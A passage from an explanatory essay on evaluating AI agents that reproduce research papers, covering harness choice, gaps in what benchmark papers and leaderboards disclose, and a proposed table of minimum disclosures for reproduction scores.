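A common objection to a locked harness is that it favours models whose developers trained or tuned them for it. Salunkhe and colleagues chose a plain harness for RECLAIM to avoid this, but a plain harness isn't necessarily neutral. In PI, which is very plain, GPT-6 Astra did far better than Claude Opus 5 on the hard command-line tasks.

Letting each developer use its own harness doesn't solve the problem either. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of the three task sets, but OpenAI's Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. Some of these differences were only a few points and could be due to chance. Developers also put different amounts of work into their harnesses, so comparing each company's own product measures that work as well as the model.

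A locked harness can show that model A beat model B in that harness, but the objection is right that this doesn't establish that model A is better at reproducing papers. The best test of that broader claim is a second harness with a different design. A benchmark could also run separate contests, as MLPerf does. One would lock the harness to compare models, and the other would let entrants choose their own harness to show the best complete agent.

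### What benchmark papers leave out

These remedies work only if readers can find out what a developer ran. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), an auditor checked eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older question-and-answer or coding tests. One of the agent benchmarks, MLE-bench, covers machine-learning engineering, and the others cover software, web, computer-use and tool-use tasks.

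The auditor scored each paper from 0 to 1 for disclosing the benchmark version, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38, and the papers on older tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models. None fully identified the software environment with a digest, a fingerprint that changes if anything in the environment does. Several gave only a name, which can later refer to different software, and many didn't give even that.

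This was a small audit by one person who read each paper once, and another auditor might have marked some papers differently. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They suggest that evaluation software should record the missing details automatically.

Leaderboards have similar gaps. Liu and colleagues found a single usable model name for only 61 of the 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified. Kapoor and colleagues found that companies sometimes replace a model without changing its name, so even an exact name may not identify the model that was tested.

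For a reproduction benchmark, the details of the agent's run are only part of what readers need. They also have to know what the agent received from the original authors and how the benchmark compared its results with the paper's. Publishing results for each paper is especially useful, because anyone can then repeat the paired test. Full logs may reveal solutions that end up in later models' training data, so a benchmark with private papers might release logs only for its public ones. A minimum disclosure for a reproduction score would be:

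| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Score | Papers reproduced out of papers attempted, or the average partial score and its formula; a 95% interval and what it covers |
| Benchmark | Version, variant and list of papers |
| Materials | Whether the agent had the paper, code, data, weights, target result and internet access |
| Model | Exact version, provider, dates of the runs, reasoning effort and any fallback model |
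| Harness | Name and version, prompts, tools, handling of long contexts, and rules for retrying and stopping |
| Machine | Hardware, and a digest of the software environment |
| Limits and use | Time, computing power and money allowed per paper, and how much the agent used |
| Runs | Number per paper, how they were combined, and how crashes and timeouts counted |
| Measurement | Evaluation protocol and tolerance for each target result, with any departure from the paper |
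| Grader | Rubric version, judge model and version, and agreement with human graders |
| Human help | Every intervention during a run, and any answers that people regraded |
| Contamination and cheating | End date of the model's training data, publication dates of the papers, and rule violations found |
| Records | Results for each paper and run, with logs where possible |
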